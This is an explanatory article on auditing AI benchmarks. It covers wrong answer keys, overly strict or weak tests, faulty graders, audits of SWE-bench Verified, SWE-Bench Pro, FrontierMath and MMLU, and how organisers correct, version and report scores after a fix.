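The parties can rule out several causes without running the model again. They compare model versions and item lists, count failed requests in the logs, and regrade both sets of stored outputs with the same grader. If a gap between their scores remains, each party tries to reproduce the other's score using the other's setup. A party that can't is probably missing an undisclosed setting.

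Once both setups work, the parties change one setting and hold the rest constant, with enough runs to distinguish the effect from noise. OpenAI did not publish the separate effect of each setting for ARC-AGI-3. It gave the joint effect of retained reasoning and compaction, and its setup also measured the length limit in tokens instead of characters. OpenAI says the two limits are similar in practice, because most of the text is grids that use one token per character.

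Testing each setting alone can miss effects that appear only in combination. These scores are invented, but their extremes are close to OpenAI's:

| | Old messages deleted | Old messages summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded | 13% | 16% |
| Reasoning retained | 30% | 38% |

Starting from the official setup, retaining the reasoning adds 17 points and summarising adds 3. Doing both adds 25, which is 5 more than the sum of the separate gains. This may be because a summary is more useful when there is reasoning to summarise. No single figure describes the effect of summarising, since it adds 3 points without retained reasoning and 8 with it.

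GPT-6 Astra's real results show a much larger interaction. Raising reasoning from none to the maximum added 27.5 points in the standard harness but only 1.9 in the adapted one, partly because the adapted scores had almost no room to rise. An evaluator who tested the reasoning level in only one harness would have badly misjudged its effect in the other.

If two setups differ in five settings, testing every combination takes 32 setups. The parties can reduce this to 12, including the two originals, by starting from each party's setup in turn and changing each setting on its own. If a setting has about the same effect from both starting points, the parties can attribute that many points of the score gap to it. If the effects differ, they test that setting in combination with the others. If the scores still differ by more than noise once the model, provider and harness all match, the parties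 have to compare individual items and how each side marked them.

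## How is it shown that an item was marked wrongly?

A dispute about an item starts when one side claims that a model's right answer was marked wrong or its wrong answer was marked right. Audits published in 2026 found faults in 1% to 42% of the items in well-known benchmarks. Much of that range is explained by how the auditors chose which items to examine, which also affects whether their corrections made the scores more accurate or merely higher.

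### What can be wrong with an item

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. One MMLU question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports an entertainment system made in China. The keyed answer is that both fall, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). But if an American pays $1,000 for the system, consumer spending rises by $1,000 and net exports fall by $1,000. GDP includes both, so it doesn't change. Other keys were copied incorrectly. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, describes cases in which the correct answer in the original source is B but MMLU lists C.

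Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Each PubMedQA question is about the findings of a medical study and has the answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". One item is about whether a count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level do. The answer in the key is "maybe", but all twelve models given the question in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) answered "yes". The dispute is over how many qualifications turn a "yes" into a "maybe", which the item doesn't specify.

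In coding benchmarks the tests are the answer key, and they can be too strict. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real repair to open-source software. The model gets the original problem report and the old code, and must pass hidden tests that were mostly written for the human programmer's repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks in detail. In one, pylint-4551, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the human programmer chose and the problem report never mentions. If a model solves the problem with a function of any other name, the tests crash before they check what its code does.

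The tests for sympy-18199 check for fixes that the task description doesn't request. The human fix corrected three faults in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, but the description mentions only one, a missing solution at zero. A model that fixes only that fault fails the tests for the other two.

Tests can also be too weak. In the invented login task described at the start, the system must reject both an empty password and a missing one. If the answer key's tests covered only the empty password, a repair that still accepted a missing one would pass. This fault raises scores, while tests that are too strict lower them.

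A wrong answer key can also reward wrong answers. EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests whether models can find security holes in blockchain programs. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits such programs, objected that at least four of the holes listed as severe could not be exploited. Models would then get credit for reporting these false alarms and lose points for correctly leaving them out.

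Finally, the item may be sound and the grader wrong. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that rejects "$4.00" because the answer key says "4". On two physics benchmarks with rule-based graders, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) traced most of the disputed marks to the grader. Regrading with a better grader fixes these cases without changing the item.

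### Two audits of coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 problems that OpenAI kept in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699. For the audit of February 2026, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 the tests required unstated details, in 26 they covered features that had not been requested, and 7 had other problems.

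The recheck was necessary because more reviewers find more real faults, but they also raise more false alarms unless someone has to confirm each objection. If six engineers each independently object to 5% of sound tasks, 26% of sound tasks will receive at least one objection.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. A model that could pass only sound tasks would score at most 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so flawed tasks at least partly explain the slow progress OpenAI had noticed near the top.

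GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter of that name. A model may therefore pass a faulty item by using memorized knowledge of the software's history, so a pass is not evidence that the item is fair.

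OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and searched the surrounding code for conventions that might settle an unclear instruction. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed a judgment from the description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis.

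| | Tasks | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Broken, according to the agents and researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Broken, according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The order of work kept the engineers from being influenced by a ready-made argument. But they knew they were looking for faults, and they reviewed only flagged tasks. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling them would have shown how often they called a sound task broken. The 37 flagged tasks that they did not count as broken presumably had minor faults, since "not broken" was not their most common label for any flagged task.

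Checking a sample of the 445 unflagged tasks would also have shown roughly how many broken tasks the filter missed. If engineers had checked 60 and found none broken, the share of broken tasks among the 445 would probably be below 5%, or at most about 22 tasks.

The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (30). Weak tests are hard to find from a record of failures because they let bad solutions pass, so the reviewer has to think of an incomplete solution that would pass.

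The best model passed 587 of the public tasks (80.3%). The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of those passes must have been on broken ones. Weak tests could explain up to 69 of the 105. For the remaining passes, at least 36, the model must have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. Since models can pass broken tasks, the share of broken tasks alone isn't enough to work out a model's correct score.

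### FrontierMath after two human checks

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist days. Another mathematician reviewed each problem before Epoch AI accepted it. According to a summary on systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two whose answers were too easy to guess.

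In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were correct but would wait for a human review before releasing new scores. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

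How misleading the earlier review was depends on what counts as an error. Two wrong answers in 35 problems is a rate of 6% (95% interval 2–19%), far below the 42% found later. If the missing assumptions were in six other problems, the rate was 23% (12–39%). The 23% is the fairest figure to compare with the 42%, which covers every error that Epoch AI addressed, including any that were less than fatal. That estimate was too low, but not wildly so, and treating 35 problems as a large enough sample would have been the greater mistake.

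Checking an author's solution is much quicker than solving the problem again, so a human reviewer with limited time tends to follow the author's argument and may accept a mistake in it. AI review probably helps because a model can solve the problem from scratch many times, and the reviewer can then look closely at items where its answers disagree with the key.

Outsiders can't check most of the corrections, since only twelve problems are public. They also have to consider that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI discloses.

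### Twelve models against the MMLU key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to find wrong keys. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of them, all twelve models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. EconoTimes reports how these disputes ended:

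| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Key wrong, models right | 61 |
| Key wrong, but another option was correct | 1 |
| Key wrong, and no option was fully correct | 1 |
| Unresolved | 6 |

The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases. The evidence is strongest for the 34 that experts had already corrected in MMLU-Redux, an earlier re-annotation of the benchmark, without knowing what these twelve models would answer. Yue and Vance settled the other 29 themselves, knowing that all twelve models had disagreed with the key on each question, which could have made them readier to reject it. Even if all six unresolved keys are right, 91% of the flagged keys were wrong.

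Flagging only the keys that every model opposed also missed most of the known errors. The models unanimously opposed only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions. The other 51 matter more for a ranking. A point that every model loses does not change the order, but where the models split, a wrong key gives some of them a point they did not earn and takes one from others.

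Two separate searches also allow a rough estimate of how many errors both missed, using the capture-recapture method ecologists use to count animals. The unanimous flag found 34 of the 85 errors in MMLU-Redux, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all errors, its 63 finds imply about 158 in total. The two searches together found 114, so both missed about 44. This assumes that MMLU-Redux covered all 5,406 questions and that the two methods find errors independently. Both are likely to find the obvious errors, so the true number missed is probably higher.

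### When models agree on a wrong answer

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026), a medical study, seems to point the other way. It had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer questions from medical licensing exams eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions from the benchmark MedQA, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder benchmark, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

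Yue and Vance looked only at unanimous answers that contradicted the key, and checked whether the key was wrong. Wang and colleagues instead took the key as correct and counted how often unanimous answers contradicted it. The key may be wrong in some of their 100 cases, but it is right in many. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, the stronger model Qwen 3.7 Plus matched the key on all but 68 MedQA questions. If they and Wang and colleagues used the same test set, as seems likely from the numbers, that model agreed with the key on at least 32 of the 100. Eight answers from one small model are also much weaker evidence of a faulty key than twelve answers from models by three companies.

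Still, the same flag can be reliable on one benchmark and nearly useless on another. Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong key, $u$ the chance that the models unanimously oppose a wrong key, and $s$ the chance that they unanimously oppose a correct one. The probability that a flagged key is really wrong is

$$\frac{e\,u}{e\,u + (1-e)\,s}$$

With 2% of keys wrong and a $u$ of 40%, as on MMLU, the result depends almost entirely on how often the models share a mistake:

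| Sound items on which all models share a mistake | Flagged keys that are really wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 8% | 9% |

The last row gives the rate at which Qwen3-8B was unanimously wrong on MedQA. MMLU is easy for current models, so they rarely all miss a sound question, and when they all disagree with the key, that is strong evidence that the key is wrong. Shared mistakes are common on difficult questions, which is where people most want help checking the key.

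Models from different companies share mistakes partly because they learned from the same texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about official texts, such as EU regulations, that were first published with a serious error. All five models gave the same version on nine questions, and on three of those it was the erroneous one. For instance, all five answered that a test for plastics in contact with food was optional, as in the first published text, although the corrected text makes it mandatory. An auditor who relied on their agreement would have changed a correct answer key to a wrong one.

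Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured how often three models that answer questions about images made the same mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key. The paper calls these questions candidates for human review, not errors.

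Repeating a question in another form gives only limited protection against wrong answers. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question with its options in eight different orders. Depending on the model, 12.1% to 27.0% of the questions got the same wrong answer in all eight orders.

Questions that every model fails are nevertheless a good place to look first. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a benchmark of questions about photographs, in which ten people had answered each question. The official answer was in dispute for 34% of the open-ended questions overall and 79% of those that every model failed. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, usually with a mixture of wrong answers. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and in some of these cases the test turned out to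 be at fault. A shared wrong answer suggests either a bad key or a common misconception, whereas a mixture suggests that the question is hard.

### From a flag to a ruling

Flags can be wrong for mundane reasons. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) searched old Taiwanese exam papers for questions that had appeared more than once with different official answers, and flagged 27. In 14 cases, the questions referred to different figures that were missing from the text version. In nine, the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation, and two more had harmless explanations. Only two were real conflicts. A challenge therefore needs several steps after the flag, and the audits of 2026 show what each contributes.

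Next, someone qualified should answer the item without seeing the key or the model's answer. None of the human or AI reviewers in the SWE-Bench Pro and medical audits did this. The engineers could see the reference solution, and the medical auditor could see the key. An official answer can anchor a reviewer, just as another grader's argument can. For a coding task, the engineer can list what a correct solution has to do, using only the description, before opening the tests. In pylint-4551, a list made this way would not include a function named `get_annotation`.

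If the independent answer differs from the key, a second reviewer should try to defend the key. In a November 2026 audit, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave Claude Opus 5.5 a shuffled set of 612 medical questions: 107 that all twelve models had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 chosen at random from those every model had answered correctly. Claude saw neither the models' answers nor which group a question belonged to. It chose its own answer and then rated the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every objection.

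| Group | Questions | First objections | Left after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 68 | 65 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 |
| Solved by all twelve models | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The defence removed 11 of the 136 objections. A low number can mean that the first auditor was careful or that the defender was weak. The defender was also an AI model, so it could share the auditor's blind spots. Wang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. When they showed their model evidence against its unanimous answers, it dropped a larger share of its votes for wrong answers (14.0–26.5%) than for correct ones (3.3–5.5%), but it kept most of the wrong votes.

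A defence is useful mainly because it gives the expert an argument to assess. Someone defending the MMLU key on imports could argue that the buyer would otherwise have bought an American system, in which case GDP would be lower. An economist might not have considered that reading without the defence, but could then reply that the question mentions no such purchase.

An expert then has to rule on the objection, and needs more options than "right" and "wrong". Of the 125 objections that survived in the medical audit, the auditor attributed 22 to a wrong key, 3 to an outdated key, 37 to another equally defensible answer, and 63 to an ambiguous or otherwise flawed question. Only the first two groups support replacing the key, since an ambiguous question, for example, may have no answer that deserves the point.

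No clinician ruled on these questions, so Nananukul and Kejriwal describe them as needing review. Their results show why a ruling is needed. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The objection survived on 59 of these, and the defender's own answer matched the models' on only 45. An evaluator who simply replaced the key with the models' choice would have been wrong, or at least unsupported, about half the time.

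The last step is to publish the reasons, including those for rejected objections. *OpenTWBench* gives the cause of all 27 flags, so a reader can check the 25 dismissals as well as the two confirmed conflicts. Likewise, the pylint example is persuasive because OpenAI published the description, the line of test code and the resulting error message, so a programmer can see in a minute that the objection is correct.

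Auditors should publish their code too, because their own tools can fail. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program filled in missing model answers from the answer key. After they fixed this, the number of unanimous conflicts rose elevenfold.

### Why passes need auditing too

An audit that examines only failures can only raise the score. Suppose a model answers 70% of items correctly, and the grader wrongly fails 5% of its correct answers and wrongly passes 10% of its incorrect ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancel:

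| | Score |
|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.0% |
| Original score | 69.5% |
| After correcting wrong failures only | 73.0% |
| After correcting both kinds of error | 70.0% |

Every correction in the third row is justified, but the audit left the score six times further from the true value than before.

The physics audit shows how large one-sided corrections can be. Across nine benchmark-model pairs, the average score rose by 46 points after the researchers excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading. In three sets of problems from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 disputed cases to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that 12 of 250 answers across six tests were real physics errors.

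The graders had marked all 250 of these answers as incorrect. The answers are convincing evidence that the graders failed many correct answers, but they don't show how many incorrect answers passed. Part of the rise also comes from dropping questions, so the new and old scores are from different tests.

Examining only some models' failures creates another bias. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, began by reviewing the rejected answers of a few models and one person. The researchers realised that this was unfair, because only those models could gain points for unexpected but valid answers. They then reviewed every other rejected answer that had occurred at least six times, 532 in all, and rescored every model with the extended key. Only three of the 532 deserved acceptance, but the researchers could not have known how little the key would change without checking.

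Showing that wrong passes are rare takes a fairly large sample. As with the unflagged coding tasks, 60 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of up to 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean checks. The 60 solved questions in the medical audit are therefore a modest check, and mainly show that the auditor did not object to everything. When twelve models accept a wrong key because of a common misconception, a thirteenth may well accept it too.

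Reviewers can find more wrong passes by checking where such errors are likely. In coding, they can write additional tests and run them on solutions that passed. They can also examine passes on items already known to be faulty, which is how OpenAI noticed GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only`. On multiple-choice tests, correcting a confirmed key error should lower some models' scores if the models gave different answers, so an audit that reports only gains has probably left out the losses.

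The meaning of an audit's main figure also depends on which items were examined. The table shows the faults found among those items and the share of the whole benchmark that these faults make up.

| Audit | Why the items came under review | Faulty among those reviewed | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 of 138 | At least 16% |
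| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | A filter flagged them | 249 of 286 | At least 34% |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of the full set | – | 42% |
| MMLU preprint | Twelve models opposed the key | 63 of 69, six unresolved | At least 1% |
| Medical audit | Mostly questions that models missed or disagreed on | 125 of 612 | At least 4% |

The minimums hold only if the reviewers' rulings were right. The medical figure is the least certain, since no human confirmed it.

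### When the auditor is a competitor

OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmarks it audited, and it chose when to audit them. A developer in that position could look for faults in a test when its rivals start to do well on it, and ignore tests on which it leads. That choice of targets would favour the developer even if every finding were correct. The suspicion is reasonable for SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI recommended the benchmark only months before telling developers to stop relying on it.

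The published evidence suggests that OpenAI did not invent the faults. OpenAI described its method, employed outside reviewers, and reported both the lower and the higher count of broken tasks. Several findings were also embarrassing for the company. The February audit showed that OpenAI had let at least 82 faulty tasks through its own 2024 selection, and that its model had memorised material from the test, as had models from Anthropic and Google. The July audit showed that OpenAI's February advice was wrong. Readers can check the pylint and sympy examples without trusting OpenAI.

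However, such examples do not verify a total. A reader who accepts that two tasks are broken still has to trust OpenAI about the other 80, and about how its reviewers distinguished strict tests from unfair ones. The gap of 49 tasks between its two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro shows how much that judgment can vary even within one company. Publishing a verdict with reasons for each task would let a rival recheck a random sample. If the rival found no errors in 50 randomly chosen verdicts, then probably at most about 6% of all the verdicts would be wrong, whatever the auditor's motives were.

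To remove the bias in timing, the benchmark's organisers can commit to audits at fixed intervals, or whenever any model reaches a certain score, and accept flags from every developer by the same deadline. Checking the verdicts would not remove that bias. The organisers should also audit a replacement before recommending it. By OpenAI's own figures, the known share of broken tasks was about twice as high in the benchmark it recommended as in the one it gave up.

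## What should happen to published scores after a correction?

By the time an audit confirms that an item is faulty, a benchmark's organisers may have published scores for hundreds of models. They can drop the item, repair it and regrade the stored outputs, repair it and rerun every model, or retire the whole benchmark. Whichever they choose, they should treat every model alike, give the corrected benchmark a new version number and keep the old scores available. Organisers also change scores when they decide to measure something else, so they should tell readers whether a change corrects an error or reflects a change in what the benchmark measures.

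### When a regrade is enough

A regrade is enough if the correction doesn't change anything the models were shown. For example, if the organisers of MMLU correct the key to the question about imports and GDP but leave the question and its options the same, a program can mark each model's stored answer against the new key in seconds. If they reword the question, the stored answers apply only to the old wording, and a rerun is needed to find out how the models handle the new one.

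Some faults can be fixed in either the tests or the task description. In the coding task pylint-4551, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't give that name. The organisers could rewrite the tests to accept any name and run them on the stored code. They could instead add the name to the description. That edit takes a minute, but solutions written without the name would still fail, so every model would have to attempt the task again. If an agent could run the tests while it worked, changing the tests also requires a rerun, because the agent might have worked differently with the new ones.

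Artificial Analysis, a private firm, combines evaluations, currently nine, into a single Intelligence Index. The version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* contains examples of several remedies.

| What changed | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How marks combine into a score | Recalculate from the stored marks | AA-Briefcase v1.1, a test of office work, uses a new statistical model to turn comparisons into ratings |
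| The answer key, tests or grader | Regrade the stored outputs | SciCode, a test of scientific programming, now gives submitted code 300 seconds to finish instead of 60 |
| The question, instructions or working environment | Rerun every model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 has the same 89 tasks as before, with repaired instructions and environments |
| Nothing, because nobody can repair the item | Drop the item and recalculate | Epoch AI removed 12 FrontierMath problems |

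A grader can be wrong even when its answer key is correct. In the SciCode case, the grader failed correct but slow programs because it stopped them after a minute. Artificial Analysis only had to rerun the models' existing code with a longer time limit.

Rerunning models costs more than rescoring stored outputs, and it may be impossible for old models that providers have withdrawn. If only some items changed, the organisers can rerun those and keep the stored outputs for the rest, as long as the model version and harness are the same. They must rerun all the changed items, including those the model had passed. A model that is no longer available keeps its score under the benchmark's old version number and has no score under the new one.

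### The same number of errors, with different effects

A correction can change every model's score without changing the ranking, or change the ranking while barely moving the average score. Suppose three models are scored on a benchmark of 100 items, and ten of the answer keys turn out to be wrong. Each model loses a point for every answer that matched a wrong key and gains one for every answer that matches the corrected key.

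| | Original score | Corrected, if every model had all ten right | Corrected, if the models' answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 80 | 66 |
| Model B | 66 | 76 | 71 |
| Model C | 60 | 70 | 62 |

In the first case, all three models gain ten points and the order stays the same. In the second, model A had matched six of the wrong keys but matches only two of the corrected ones, so it loses four points. Model B had matched two and now matches seven, so it gains five points and takes first place. The average score rises by only one point. An announcement that "scores changed by one point on average" would be true but would leave out that B now ranks above A, which matters most to anyone choosing between them.

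If the ten items were dropped instead, models A and B in the second case would each have 64 of the remaining 90 items right and tie at 71.1%. Dropping an item is reasonable when nobody can establish the right answer, but otherwise it discards evidence, here that B answered seven of the ten items correctly and A answered two.

Dropping items also raises the score of any model that had failed them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 update removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, leaving 43. A model that had solved 35 problems and failed all seven of those removed would go from 70% to 81% without solving anything new. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI removed only five of 300 problems, so scores there change by at most a point or two.

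### What a changelog should contain

Epoch AI handled the FrontierMath correction well in most respects. After its warning in May, it gave the new version a number, published how many problems it had corrected and removed in each part of the benchmark, and kept the old version online. Anyone who finds an old FrontierMath score can therefore look up which set of problems it came from.

The changelog does not separate the 135 repaired problems by type of repair. Epoch AI could re-mark stored submissions if it had corrected only the answer, but it had to run the model again if it had added a missing assumption to the problem. Most of the problems are private, so Epoch AI can't publish each change, but it could publish how many problems received each type of repair without revealing their contents.

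A changelog is also more useful if it gives the size of the effect. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of the model judges used for its index and adopted a repaired grader for a test of banking assistants. It reported that most models moved by less than a point, that the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and that the same models stayed at the top. This is useful, but changes of less than a point can matter. On that version of the index, Claude Fable 5 scored 62.1, GPT-6 Astra 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, so shifts of less than a point could reorder all three. A table of old and new scores for every model would have shown whether the order changed.

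### When repair is not worth it

Retiring a benchmark makes sense when too many items are faulty, or when models have memorised the material, which a better answer key can't fix. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified for both reasons, and within months it withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro. Neither benchmark appears in the coding table of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page from September, which uses newer tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0.

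When a developer stops reporting a benchmark, others can keep using its scores. In November 2026, Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, still plotted SWE-bench Verified rising from 31% to 83%, and told readers that a line near the top of the chart means AI has matched or outperformed human experts. But 83% is about the most a model could score without passing any of the tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty. Whoever hosts a retired benchmark's scores should show the known share of faulty items next to them.

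### The Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics scores

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a much larger correction in February 2025. Its Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models partly by their results on MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the grader could fail at each of its three steps. It first looked for a fixed closing sentence that announced the answer, and marked the model wrong if the sentence was missing. It then converted the answer into symbols, which often failed for intervals and matrices. Finally, it compared the result with the answer key, but did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

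Hugging Face replaced this grader with Math-Verify and applied it to all 3,751 models ever submitted. The average model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, probably because the answers are often sets or matrices. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek's models usually put the answer in a box, a common convention in mathematical typesetting that the old grader couldn't read.

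The top four places on the overall leaderboard did not change. Some models rose by 200 places or more, but 200 places is only about 5% of the field, and neighbouring models were mostly too close to tell apart. The changes within MATH-Hard matter more. Nvidia's AceMath models took over the top of that ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them, so the old grader's scores had misled anyone looking for a good open mathematics model.

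The error was only in the grader, so regrading the stored answers would have been enough. Hugging Face calls the work a re-evaluation but does not say whether it ran the models again. If it did, variation between runs would hardly affect the average over 3,751 models, but it could account for part of the change in an individual model's score.

Whether all of this was a correction depends on what MATH-Hard was supposed to measure. Each prompt included five worked examples that showed the required closing sentence, and a model that ignored them had failed to follow the format. The leaderboard's team first took roughly this view. When a user asked about an oddly low Qwen result (SandInTheDunes, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*), the team replied that such models did not follow the format of the examples. Hugging Face later decided that the score should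 reflect mathematical ability alone. That is the better view of a mathematics benchmark, and rejecting 0.333333 was an error on either view. But DeepSeek's large gains came mainly from the decision about format, and Hugging Face did not report the effect of that decision separately from the effect of fixing wrongly rejected answers.

Hugging Face was right to regrade every model. It noticed the fault because Qwen's scores were far below those its developer reported, and correcting only Qwen would have been unfair to less prominent models with the same problem. A more permissive grader can also accept wrong answers, so the new grader needs checking for this. Hugging Face wrote that the problems were "completely fixed", yet its table of examples shows the new grader extracting 4 from a boxed answer of 41. This may be a typo in the post. An audit of a few hundred newly accepted answers would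 have been more reassuring than the examples.

### The moving figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the launch page for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it up again about two hours later with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes for Fortune from copies in the Internet Archive. Several figures changed again the next day, and the page later showed most of the original ones:

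| | First version, 3 September | Changed to | Evening of 4 September | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Recent ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

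OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". It would not disclose why it took the page down, but said the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

Noise is a plausible explanation for the mathematics scores. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the fall from 87.8% to 78% is a drop from 36 solved problems to 32, and two runs of one model can easily differ by four. But noise doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another instead of averaging them, or why it then changed its mind. The hallucination rates are harder to assess. Both models' rates fell by two to three points at the same time and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a change of settings or grading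 than chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, pointed out to Forlini that OpenAI had not published the number of test items.

Other changes had definite causes and were not "noise". OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% on the recent version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. On ARC-AGI-3, a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%, its score at the maximum reasoning level, and the published page gave 99.9%, its best score at any level. That change at least follows the page's stated rule that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

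The evidence that OpenAI adjusted the figures to flatter Astra is mixed. For some hours, Astra's hallucination rate was half its earlier value and its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics was twice as large. But the ExploitBench change favoured the older model. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%, and both kept all or nearly all of those gains. Forlini notes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards. According to a footnote on OpenAI's page, however, it ran the Claude models on this test itself.

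The stronger complaint is that readers could not tell what had happened. Someone who copied the table on the evening of 3 September has figures that no longer match the page and no way to learn which are right. Translations can also differ from the original. OpenAI's Dutch page gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, while the English page gives 93.7%, a difference of one question in 198. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes before a launch are normal, but that companies should report what changed in the assessment when they revise a score. For ExploitBench, two sentences would have been enough: "GPT-5.6 Sol's score is 5.5%, not 11.5%. The higher figure used a reasoning level that is not on sale."

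### When the organiser changes the measure

A correction replaces a score that was wrong by the benchmark's own definition. If organisers instead change the measure, the old scores may still be correct under the old one. The distinction matters to a developer whose model drops in the ranking, because only a correction implies that the model never deserved its place.

In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place. About a week later, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of the index, and Kimi dropped to ninth (Pearl, 2026, *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*). The new version added three tests, removed four and changed the weights. Artificial Analysis had not found any errors in Kimi's earlier scores. Kimi had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10% in both versions.

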